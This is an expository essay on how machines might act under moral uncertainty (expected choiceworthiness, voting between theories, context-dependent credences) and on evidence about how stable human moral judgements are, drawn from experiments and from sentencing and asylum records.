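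Suppose utilitarianism gives the insulin room a value of 30 and the patient's room a value of 1, based on the number of lives saved by protecting each room. Deontology, with a rule to fight fires wherever someone is in immediate danger, gives the insulin room 0 and the patient's room 10. These illustrative numbers do not come from Szabo and Modgil.

MacAskill and colleagues defend, as their default method, maximising expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons that a theory gives for an option. The machine multiplies each theory's value for an option by its credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

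score(*a*) = sum over all theories of (credence in the theory × value of *a* on that theory)

If the robot has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the insulin room scores 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. The patient's room scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, so the robot saves the insulin.

If there were only enough insulin to save 8 people, that room would score 4 and the robot would save the patient. With enough for 11 or more, it would save the insulin instead. Like a follower of Ross, the robot could look like a deontologist at one fire and a utilitarian at the next, although its credences never change. The same method kept the hospital manager from paying for round trips.

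Its weak point is the deontologist's 10. Lives saved are a natural unit for a utilitarian, but nothing in deontology makes the patient's room worth 10 rather than 100. MacAskill and colleagues explain that many theories specify only how differences between options compare. Multiplying all of such a theory's values by ten leaves the theory unchanged, much as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperatures unchanged. But if deontology's values become 0 and 100, the patient's room scores 50.5 and the insulin room still scores 15, which reverses the verdict even though the theories and credences haven't changed. Other theories only rank options from best to worst, so they provide no numbers to add.

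### Voting between theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried to avoid this problem with a principle of "proportional say", which makes a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on the scale of its values. They trained software agents by trial and error on simple versions of the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one.

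In the first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own software player with a fixed number of votes to cast for or against actions. The program multiplies each player's votes by its theory's credence. When the agent faced only one decision, each player learned to cast all its votes for its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many lives were at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, and the number of people in the second was unknown, the players saved some votes for later and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

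Nash voting was also bad at compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman added a third option, pushing a large man in front of the trolley, and put two people on the side track. Pushing the man was best and doing nothing was worst on the utilitarian values, and the reverse was true on the deontological values. Diverting the trolley was second best on both, but the agent almost never did it.

Their second method, variance voting, adjusts each theory's values to have the same average and spread, then weights them by credence and adds them. This produced the compromise and took account of the number of lives. But it had a different fault. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that would harm a great many people, many of the agent's choices changed from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, even though both theories ranked doomsday last. Doomsday's utilitarian value was so low that the adjustment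 almost eliminated the difference between the other two options.

The same thing could happen in the clinic. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.6 in ranking by benefit and 0.4 in ranking by waiting time, and it adjusts the values separately each day. On Monday, Ana beats Ben by 0.2 to −0.2. On Tuesday, Carla's figures match Ana's and Dev's match Ben's, but there is also a third patient, Ivo. He joined the list a month ago, and the treatment would shorten his life by six years, so he comes last on both waiting time and benefit. With him on the list, Dev beats Carla by 0.72 to 0.42. The system followed one fixed rule but gave opposite verdicts on like cases. Ecoffet and Lehman measure the spread across all the situations an agent meets, so one patient like Ivo would have little effect on their version, but an option that is always available can still distort it.

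Some fault of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system without an element of chance can satisfy two reasonable conditions, unless one voter always gets its way. The first is that the system never chooses an option if there is another that every voter prefers. The second is that adding an option that loses never changes the winner. Variance voting meets the first condition and fails the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does the reverse, but have not proved it.

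### Credences that depend on the case

The methods so far give a theory the same credence in every case. Szabo and Modgil think the credence should depend on the circumstances. Rules work badly in situations that their writers didn't foresee, so novelty should lower the credence of rule-based theories. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park shouldn't stop an ambulance from reaching an injured person. Utilitarian calculations work badly when a machine lacks the time or computing power to predict consequences. The insulin seems so valuable to the robot because it predicts that the blockade will last. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon, but the patient will die without help however long it lasts.

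They represent this by assigning each theory a reliability between 0 and 1 for each action. Utilitarianism gets 0.1 for the insulin room, where the forecast is poor, and 1 for the patient's room. Deontology gets 1 for both. Their first method has two steps.

1. Multiply each theory's credence by its reliability for that room.
2. Divide the results by their total, so that the credences for the room again add up to 1.

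With the illustrative numbers, the first step gives 0.05 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology in the insulin room. Dividing each by the total, 0.55, gives new credences of about 0.09 and 0.91. The insulin room now scores 30 × 0.09, or about 2.7, while the patient's room still scores 5.5, so the robot saves the patient. The paper's second method takes the smaller of credence and reliability instead of multiplying them. It gives credences of about 0.17 and 0.83, and the robot still saves the patient.

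| | Insulin room | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Value on utilitarianism | 30 | 1 |
| Value on deontology | 0 | 10 |
| Score with equal credences | 15 | 5.5 |
| Score after multiplying by reliability | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Score after taking the smaller number | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The reversal depends on the inputs. With the first method, it happens only if the reliability is below about 0.22. With the second, enough insulin for 34 people would change the verdict back. If the patient's room were worth 1 under deontology instead of 10, the insulin would win under both methods, so the problem of comparing theories remains.

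A utilitarian may object that a poor forecast is no reason to doubt her theory, because she would include uncertainty about the forecast in her calculation. If the blockade has a one in three chance of lasting, and the insulin saves nobody unless it lasts, the insulin saves 10 people on average. At equal credences, the patient's room then wins by 5.5 to 5 without any discount. But the robot may be just as wrong about the chances, and it has no time to check them. The discount is more plausible as a rough allowance for errors that the robot can't estimate.

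Giving each action its own credences has a stranger consequence, which Szabo and Modgil illustrate with different numbers. The robot now has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory like Hare's. It has so little computing power that all its calculations have a reliability of 0.1. Under the two-level theory, the robot has to calculate the value of the insulin, but a rule about saving lives covers the patient, so the theory's reliability for the patient's room is 1.

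| | Insulin room | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Value on act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Value on the two-level theory | 4 | 3 |
| New credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| New credence in the two-level theory | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Score | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Both theories rank the insulin room higher, but the patient's room has the higher expected choiceworthiness. In the insulin room, the theories are equally unreliable, so the discounts cancel out and the credences stay the same. In the patient's room, almost all the credence moves to the two-level theory, which assigns both rooms higher values than the other theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can produce such results with either of their methods. Variance voting cannot, because it keeps each theory's weight the same across options.

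They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, but a simpler, invented case shows the same effect. Suppose an easy department admits 65% of women and 60% of men, and a hard one admits 25% of women and 20% of men. If 80 of 100 men apply to the easy department but 20 of 100 women do, and the rest apply to the hard one, the university admits 52 men and 33 women. The theories correspond to the departments, and the credences to the shares of applicants.

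Szabo and Modgil conclude that the result is not a problem. The comparison with Berkeley explains the arithmetic but arguably supports the opposite conclusion. Berkeley's total was misleading, so people had to look at each department to find out whether it favoured men. By the same reasoning, the robot should trust the two theories when they agree. MacAskill and colleagues likewise see an important objection to choosing an option that every theory under consideration forbids when all of them permit another. A hospital that passed over a patient in this way could not tell her of any moral theory that supported the decision. Designers could avoid this by first discarding any option that every theory ranks below some other option.

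*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) proposes another role for context, which is to set how strict a model's constraints are. It draws on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and uses expected shortfall, a measure of how bad the bad outcomes are overall. The constraints are stricter in fields with established ethical guidelines, such as medicine, and looser where fewer are agreed, so a hospital's ranking system would have less freedom than most.

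### Choosing a method by cost and stakes

Hare gave no general rule for when to move from simple principles to critical thinking. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose one for machines in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They start from contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Real negotiation is usually too slow and expensive, so a machine has to estimate what people would agree to. It can do this by following an established rule, which takes little computation, or by simulating a negotiation, which takes more.

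In this model, the value of an agreement is the product of the gains that each person makes from it. This favours agreements that benefit everyone. If two people gain 4 each, the product is 16, but if one gains 7 and the other gains 1, it is only 7. The machine should pick the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses. It should therefore simulate a negotiation only if doing so is likely to lead to a sufficiently better agreement than following the rule would.

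Levine and colleagues tested a simple version on four language models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They instructed the models to follow a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. The main test had 240 cases about AI assistants. In one, an assistant can save a project by retrieving a work email from the private archive of a colleague who is away. The project would bring the team $1.2 million in bonuses and secure everyone's jobs, including the colleague's.

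Models that used only rules gave short answers but did poorly on the 120 hard cases, where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models that always simulated a negotiation were almost perfect but wrote the most. Models that chose between the two methods fell in between on length and accuracy, and the benefit of choosing was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest model.

However, "accuracy" here means agreement with contractualism. Levine and colleagues counted breaking the rule as the correct answer in every hard case, and when they instructed the models to simulate a negotiation, they told them to treat its outcome as the moral answer. Someone who thinks that only the colleague can give permission to open her archive would mark the same answers wrong. The test shows that models can follow a meta-rule about when to think harder, but it can't show that contractualism is the right standard for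 judging the results.

A ranking system that takes the amount of computing into account may also treat like cases differently. It might follow the waiting list and treat Ben on Monday, when computing is scarce, then simulate a negotiation and treat Carla on Tuesday, when it is plentiful. This is more defensible than going by the day of the week, because computing used for one patient may delay the others. But Ana would still have a complaint, which the hospital could have prevented by buying more computing power.

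### Whether the meta-rule is right

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing how to combine moral considerations is itself a moral decision. They imagine a system that decides whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl" from social media. The photograph shows a naked child, which counts against keeping it, but it is also a historical document and in the public domain, which both count in favour. If the system permits any option with at least two considerations in its favour, it may keep the photograph but not remove it. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, the system may do neither, because removing the photograph would suppress a historical document. The system could apply either rule consistently, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

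The same is true of the clinician's weekday rule. Szabo and Modgil say they don't claim that machines ought to adjust their credences by either of their methods. The machine also needs initial credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected, and *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) proposes sorting people into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. But a survey measures how popular a theory is, not how likely it is to be true, and somebody has to decide whom to ask. Giving the machine credences in several meta-rules wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would need another rule to combine them.

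Baum and Slavkovik recommend that designers make such assumptions explicit and keep them open to scrutiny and revision. The ministry could publish the national ranking system's credences, its discounts and the method of combining them. Carla could then find out that Dev was treated first because Ivo was on the list, and ask the ministry to change the rule.

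## Experiments on people: how stable moral judgements are

Designers can look up a machine's meta-rule, but psychologists have to infer from people's answers whether people follow one. Some AI researchers assume that people change frameworks. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) write that people usually try several approaches to an ethical question, such as deontology and consequentialism, before deciding, which is close to the switching premise. The researchers hope to give machines similar abilities. Experiments leave little doubt that people's verdicts vary, but verdicts can vary for at least four reasons.

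| Cause | How it might affect the clinician |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Two patients seem about equally deserving, and she happens to choose differently on different days |
| Irrelevant wording or order | She goes by benefit when a form lists expected deaths, and by waiting time when it lists expected survivors |
| Self-serving choice of principle | She goes by whichever criterion favours the patient she likes |
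| Relevant differences | She goes by benefit when one patient would gain much more, and by waiting time otherwise |

Only sensitivity to relevant differences resembles defensible framework switching, because that is how the two-step rule works. Anyone who offers human behaviour as a model for machines therefore needs evidence that people's moral judgements respond to relevant differences.

### The switch and the footbridge

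The trolley problem is the usual example of switching between moral principles. Many people approve of diverting the trolley onto a sidetrack (the switch case) but condemn pushing someone off a bridge to stop it (the footbridge case), although both actions kill one person and save five. They seem to count lives in the switch case and to follow a rule against killing in the footbridge case.

But the cases differ in more than their outcomes. The trolley stops only because it hits the person from the bridge, so the rescuer uses him to save the others. The person on the sidetrack plays no part in the rescue, since the five would be just as safe if the track were empty. According to the doctrine of double effect, using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. A person who accepts this doctrine can apply one framework consistently and still give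 different verdicts on the two cases, though a classic utilitarian will say that one of those verdicts is wrong.

To show that someone is inconsistent, a researcher would need to find them giving opposite verdicts on the same case, or responding to a difference they themselves consider irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, found some indirect evidence of the second. They surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics, who rated trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone saw the switch case and either "Push", in which someone pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar, or "Drop", in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path.

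The average rating was 3.7 for the switch case, 4.5 for Drop and 5.3 for Push. The doctrine of double effect could explain why Drop seemed worse than the switch case, but not why Push seemed worse than Drop by the same amount, because the rescuer uses someone's death as a means in both. The obvious remaining difference is physical contact. Yet about 60% of participants said harming someone face to face is morally the same as doing so less personally, and most of the others thought it was better. Nobody rated both Push and Drop, so no individual was inconsistent here, but the group apparently responded to something most of its members thought didn't matter.

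### The same question on another day

Psychologists can check whether people give opposite verdicts on the same case by asking them the same questions twice. Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked participants whether five actions in dilemmas of this kind were appropriate, and asked some of them again at least eight days later. The correlation between people's average answers the first and second time was 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who approved of more sacrifices than most the first time usually did so again the second time. But someone's answers can change without changing their average. A person who approves of the first action and rejects the second, then does the reverse a week later, has the same average both times.

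In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about killing one person to save five. They repeated the dilemmas 6 to 8 days later with the characters' names changed. Between 8% and 20% of participants changed sides on each dilemma, with an average of 14%. Changing sides meant switching from saying that the character should act to saying that the character should not, or the reverse. These changes were large, averaging 3.6 points on a seven-point scale. Just over half of the participants changed sides at least once, but only about 5% did so on more than two dilemmas.

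Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round to test whether some participants had switched sides because they had changed their minds. Those people would presumably keep their new answers, but participants who had switched once were more likely than others to switch again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals.

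Researchers sometimes use a single dilemma to measure whether someone leans towards utilitarianism or deontology. On these figures, about one person in seven would get a different label a week later. Many of them may just have wavered over a hard case, so the labels could exaggerate how often people switch frameworks. Judgements about dilemmas don't seem to be unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to two questionnaires about morality were about as stable.

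Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a choice much like the clinician's. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people's answers, six pairs appeared twice in every session, sometimes with the patients' positions on the screen swapped. In one of these pairs, Patient A had waited five years and would gain 10 years of life, while Patient B had waited three years and would gain 20. The patients also differed in weight, number of elderly dependants and expected working hours.

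The group was almost evenly divided over this pair, choosing Patient A 53% of the time. Individual participants were more consistent, making their more common choice 86% of the time on average. The figure was similar for the other two contested pairs and at least 99% for the three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

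Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. With Patients A and B, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. The closeness of the decision was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues used all of a person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the patients. The closer the two scores in a contested pair, the more people wavered. One would expect this from someone who uses the same criteria every day and sometimes faces a near tie. She may have a stable strategy and be indifferent between the patients, but as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients care which of them is chosen.

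Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in participants' strategies. They trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs. Predictions from models of the same person on different days matched about 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, the figure was 89%. They conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

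If that is right, it is some of the best evidence for the switching premise. But random noise could produce the same gap between 80% and 89%. If someone never changes her criteria but wavers over close cases, models of her sessions will agree less than models of a simulated participant who never wavers. Telling the two explanations apart would require simulated participants who waver as much as the real ones.

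### Order and wording

Some irrelevant influences, unlike random noise, push many people's judgements in the same direction. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 survey, the switch case got an average rating of 3.2, or slightly good, when it came first, and 4.2, or slightly bad, when it came after Push or Drop. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for other academics. Half of the participants were told to reflect and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected their ratings just as much. Philosophers who specialised in ethics, or who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, were no less affected. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers too.

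The survey also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease would kill 800 people, and respondents chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Another scenario, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they were described by how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

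The two wordings may not mean quite the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" could mean at least 600, which would make the safe programme better in the first wording than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing effects would know that the numbers were meant to be exact, so the wording should have affected them less, but it did not.

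The order effect may come partly from people trying to be consistent. When the switch case came first, 24% of participants gave it the same rating as Push, compared with 45% when Push came first. Some people who had condemned the push apparently condemned the diversion to match. If so, they tried to treat like cases alike, but their verdict still depended on which case they saw first. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) similarly argue in *Order effects in moral judgment* that order affects only judgements of actions that people normally accept, and only when an action that people reject comes immediately before. In the larger 2015 survey, ratings of Push and Drop also changed with the order, but by less.

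These results concern verdicts, which are less general than a framework. In an earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that order also affected the principles that philosophers endorsed. Among those who saw the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. In 2015 the corresponding figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not replicate. Order seems to change people's verdicts much more reliably than it changes their principles.

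Most of these experiments also compare different groups of people, so they don't directly show one person giving two answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

The way a question is presented can even make people look as if they have changed moral frameworks. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) asked participants about policies that would either knowingly harm a resource to reduce a greater harm or let the greater harm happen. When people saw one decision by itself, they resembled deontologists, because their approval of doing harm depended on how far they endorsed moral rules. When they saw both decisions together, they resembled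 utilitarians, because their approval depended on the total harm and was unaffected by whether the harm was done or allowed.

This looks more like framework switching than wavering over a kidney does, but a questionnaire's layout is a poor reason to switch frameworks. A defender could reply that people understand the stakes better when they see both options. But then the answers they gave with less understanding are probably worse, and it would be odd to build a machine that copied both sets of answers.

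### Principles that suit the conclusion

People may also choose a principle because it supports a verdict they already favour. In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues gave 88 students a version of the footbridge case. Half of them read about throwing Tyrone Payton in front of a trolley to save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic. The others read about throwing Chip Ellsworth III to save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names suggested that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. Politically liberal students were more willing to accept a consequentialist justification for sacrificing Chip than for sacrificing Tyrone, while the names made no reliable difference to more conservative students.

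Conservatives showed a similar bias in a study of 144 students during the Iraq War. They were more willing to justify a military attack by its consequences when Americans had killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqis had killed American civilians. Liberals showed no reliable difference.

The liberal students may have sincerely believed that race was relevant, for example because of past injustice. To test this, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both versions of the trolley case, one after the other. The name in the first version again affected the liberals' answers. Nearly everyone then gave the same or similar answers to the second version, and 24 of the 38 gave identical ones. Everyone said that race should not affect such decisions.

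The samples were small, and several results only just reached statistical significance. The main measure also combined approval of the particular act with agreement with general principles, so it is unclear how much the principles themselves changed. If the effect is real, it gives little support for building machines that copy it. A clinician who favoured two patients because she liked them might cite benefit for one and waiting time for the other, and believe what she said each time. These participants' answers suggest that she would be embarrassed to see the two cases side by side.

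### Trade-offs that follow a pattern

Some variation in moral judgements is more orderly than it looks. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults about an imaginary war. One country is certain to win, but it can end the war sooner by bombing the other's civilians, which would save a larger number of soldiers. In one example, six million soldiers will die if it doesn't bomb, but almost none will die if it kills four million civilians, because the enemy will surrender at once. It can also bomb less, so that some civilians and some soldiers die. Each participant judged 21 scenarios with different numbers of deaths, and then judged them again after a change in who had been willing to take part in the war.

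Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a test of rational choice from economics. Roughly, if some of a person's choices imply that one outcome is better than another, their other choices must not imply the opposite.

| Scenario | First option | Second option | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers | Save 6 million soldiers | First |
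| 2 | Save 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers | Save 5 million soldiers | Second |

In scenario 1, she gives up four million soldiers to save two million civilians, but in scenario 2, she refuses to give up even two million soldiers to save two million civilians. If she thinks that saving more people of either kind is better, no single ranking of the outcomes could lead to both choices.

Depending on the version, between 71% and 78% of participants never violated the axiom. Someone who answered at random would typically have violated it 61 times. People who always gave the same extreme answer satisfied it automatically, but about 60% of those who made compromises never violated it either.

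The participants also responded to consent. They would sacrifice more civilians if the civilians had supported the war, and fewer if the soldiers had volunteered. In a model of the average answers, where 0.5 means civilians and soldiers count equally, the weight on civilians was 0.49 when the civilians were willing, 0.61 when neither group was and 0.80 when the soldiers were. Most people changed their verdicts coherently when a relevant fact changed.

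A minority never compromised but alternated between sparing every civilian and saving the most lives. Like the firefighting robot whose credences never changed, they may have applied one standard throughout rather than switching between deontology and utilitarianism. For example, someone who thinks that one civilian counts for as much as two soldiers will protect the civilians if bombing would save fewer than two soldiers for each civilian killed, and accept the bombing if it would save more. About half of the people who alternated never violated the axiom.

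This study is good evidence that people are sensitive to relevant differences, but it gives little support to the premise that they switch between frameworks. Most participants seem to have weighed the same values against each other in every scenario.

Joshua Greene's theory fits the switching premise better. He thinks that deontological verdicts come from emotional reactions and utilitarian ones from deliberate reasoning. Guzmán and colleagues argue that this theory can't account for their results. Greene replied that it allows for compromises, and Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that it can't explain why the compromises obey the axiom. Guzmán and colleagues tested each participant in a single session of about 15 minutes, so their results are compatible with the instability that Boerstler and colleagues found. Someone could obey the axiom on two different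 days but give civilians a different weight on each.

People also make orderly exceptions to everyday rules. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 301 people when someone may skip a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In one scenario, a deli customer has dropped his spoon while eating his soup and needs another. Participants also estimated how long the person skipping the queue would delay the others, how much that person would benefit, and what would happen if everyone were allowed to do the same.

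Awad and colleagues think it is probably acceptable for him, or for someone who only wants tap water, to go to the front of the queue. It probably isn't acceptable for someone who wants to buy a soda, even if serving him would take no longer than pouring the water, so the delay can't explain the difference. They propose that people normally follow the queueing rule without much thought, but consider the outcomes and what everyone could agree to when they think about making an exception. Levine and colleagues later recommended a similar meta-rule for machines.

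If this account is correct, it is the closest these studies come to defensible framework switching. People would rely on rules in ordinary cases, and turn to consequences or agreement when something relevant has changed. One could also call this a single framework with well-understood exceptions. Awad and colleagues are working towards a theory of how rules, outcomes and agreement fit together in one mind. They add that they are studying what people think is right, which may differ from what is right.

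### Hypothetical dilemmas and real decisions

Nobody's life depended on the answers in these experiments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the worry that participants take dilemmas less seriously than they would take the same choices in real life, in which case some of the instability may be measurement error. Real decision-makers might be steadier because they care more about the result, or less steady because they are tired or under pressure. Boerstler and colleagues accept that doctors or kidney patients might have answered differently from their online participants. Court and agency records avoid this problem because they concern real people.

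The format of a dilemma can also exaggerate inconsistency. According to *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 study of AI advisers in military decisions, yes-or-no questions often hide finer trade-offs. In the wartime study, 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once when one was available. If a question offers only the two extremes, someone who would prefer a compromise has to pick one, and a small change in how she weighs the values can then move her from a "deontological" answer to a "utilitarian" one.

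### Training machines on unstable answers

Developers often use surveys to teach machines what people value, usually asking each person a question only once. Boerstler and colleagues warn that asking only once is risky when the decision is important and the options are close. Close cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but people's answers to them are also the least stable. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people about kidney allocation repeatedly over time, so that their answers are more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing judgements.

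A machine that learns from unstable answers can still be consistent. If it always picked the patient whom most people would choose, it would pick Patient A every time between Boerstler and colleagues' two patients, because A got 53% of the choices. It would treat like cases alike, but a patient like B would never get a kidney when competing with a patient like A, even though people chose B nearly half the time. If the machine instead chose each patient as often as people did, it would give opposite verdicts on identical pairs.

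Collecting more answers reduces random noise but not a bias that pushes everyone the same way. If every question in a survey describes deaths instead of survivors, a machine trained on the answers will learn to prefer gambles, and asking a million more people in the same words won't correct it. The designers could discover the problem by asking each question both ways, but they would still have to decide which answer to use.

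## Records of courts and agencies: whether human inconsistency does harm

Court and asylum records contain plenty of evidence that human inconsistency does serious harm, but they rarely show whether switching between moral frameworks caused any of it.

### Two kinds of disparity

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, distinguish disagreement between judges from inconsistency in one judge's decisions over time. They illustrate the difference with invented prison sentences that three judges give for identical cases on three occasions.

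| Occasion | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Judge Y never varies and is the harshest on average, but anyone who saw only the second occasion would think Judge Z was the harshest. A researcher who wants to measure lasting disagreement between judges needs many cases from each, so that each judge's fluctuations average out. Measuring instability requires the same judge to decide the same case more than once, which courts rarely arrange.

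Neither kind of disparity is the same as framework switching. X and Y might share a moral theory but disagree about how bad robbery is, and Z might have been in a bad mood on the second occasion.

### Disagreement between officials

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to give many judges the same case. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Eldridge and Partridge, 1974) reported an experiment on sentencing by federal judges in one region of the United States. The judges disagreed substantially about whether offenders should go to prison and for how long. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is a book about unwanted variation in professional judgement. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, the average sentence in one study was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

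Court records cover real offenders, but the cases differ as well as the judges. In *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, analysed more than 370,000 federal criminal cases from the 2007 to 2011 fiscal years and found that judges in the same courthouse could give very different typical sentences for similar cases. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations* describes a district in Virginia where one judge's median sentence for drug crimes was 30 months, while three others had medians of 120 months. The judges worked in different cities and so may have had different mixes of cases, but medians also varied within cities, from 30 to 87 months in Alexandria and from 79.5 to 120 months in Norfolk. Judges in Minnesota agreed fairly closely. TRAC cautions, in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*,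 that a difference between judges does not always amount to unwarranted disparity.

The figures for asylum are more dramatic. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined all four levels of the American asylum system, including 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In many cases, a clerk assigns the application to an official at random. Grant rates varied widely even among officials in the same office who had each handled many applicants from the same country. According to JURIST's (2007) report on the study, an applicant from China had a 76% chance of winning in the Orlando immigration court and a 7% chance in Atlanta.

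Suppose the courts in Orlando and Atlanta each heard 100 Chinese applicants, and the two groups had equally good claims. Orlando would grant asylum to 76 and Atlanta to 7. If 40 people in each group deserved it, Orlando would wrongly accept at least 36 and Atlanta would wrongly refuse at least 33, for a total of at least 69 mistakes. That minimum would be no lower if a different number in each group deserved asylum. The real groups may have differed. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that having a lawyer strongly affected an applicant's chances, but so did the judge's gender and previous career, which have nothing to do with the merits of a claim. A wrongly refused applicant may have to return to a country where she faces persecution, which is a serious harm. The US Government Accountability Office later found significant variation between immigration courts too.

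People can disagree widely even when no moral question is in dispute. In an audit that *Noise* describes, an insurance company's underwriters set prices for identical policies and its claims adjusters set payouts for identical claims. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% among underwriters and 43% among adjusters. Quotes of $8,000 and $14,000, for example, differ by about 55% of their average. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%.

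A customer who gets a high quote can try another insurer, so much of the cost of the underwriters' inconsistency fell on the company. It lost business when it charged too much and lost money when it charged too little, and one senior executive estimated the annual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. The underwriters presumably weren't applying different ethical theories, yet they set very different prices. A large gap between two judges' sentences is therefore not in itself evidence that the judges hold different moral principles.

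### One official on different occasions

The best-known evidence of inconsistency within individual judges comes from Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over a session, then returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tired the judges, who then took the easier option of leaving prisoners where they were.

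This explanation works only if the order of the cases had nothing to do with their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order was not random. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, reviews their objections. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer typically went last. Prisoners without a lawyer won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Lawyers with several clients may also have presented their strongest cases first. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation, but they didn't report whether it weakened.

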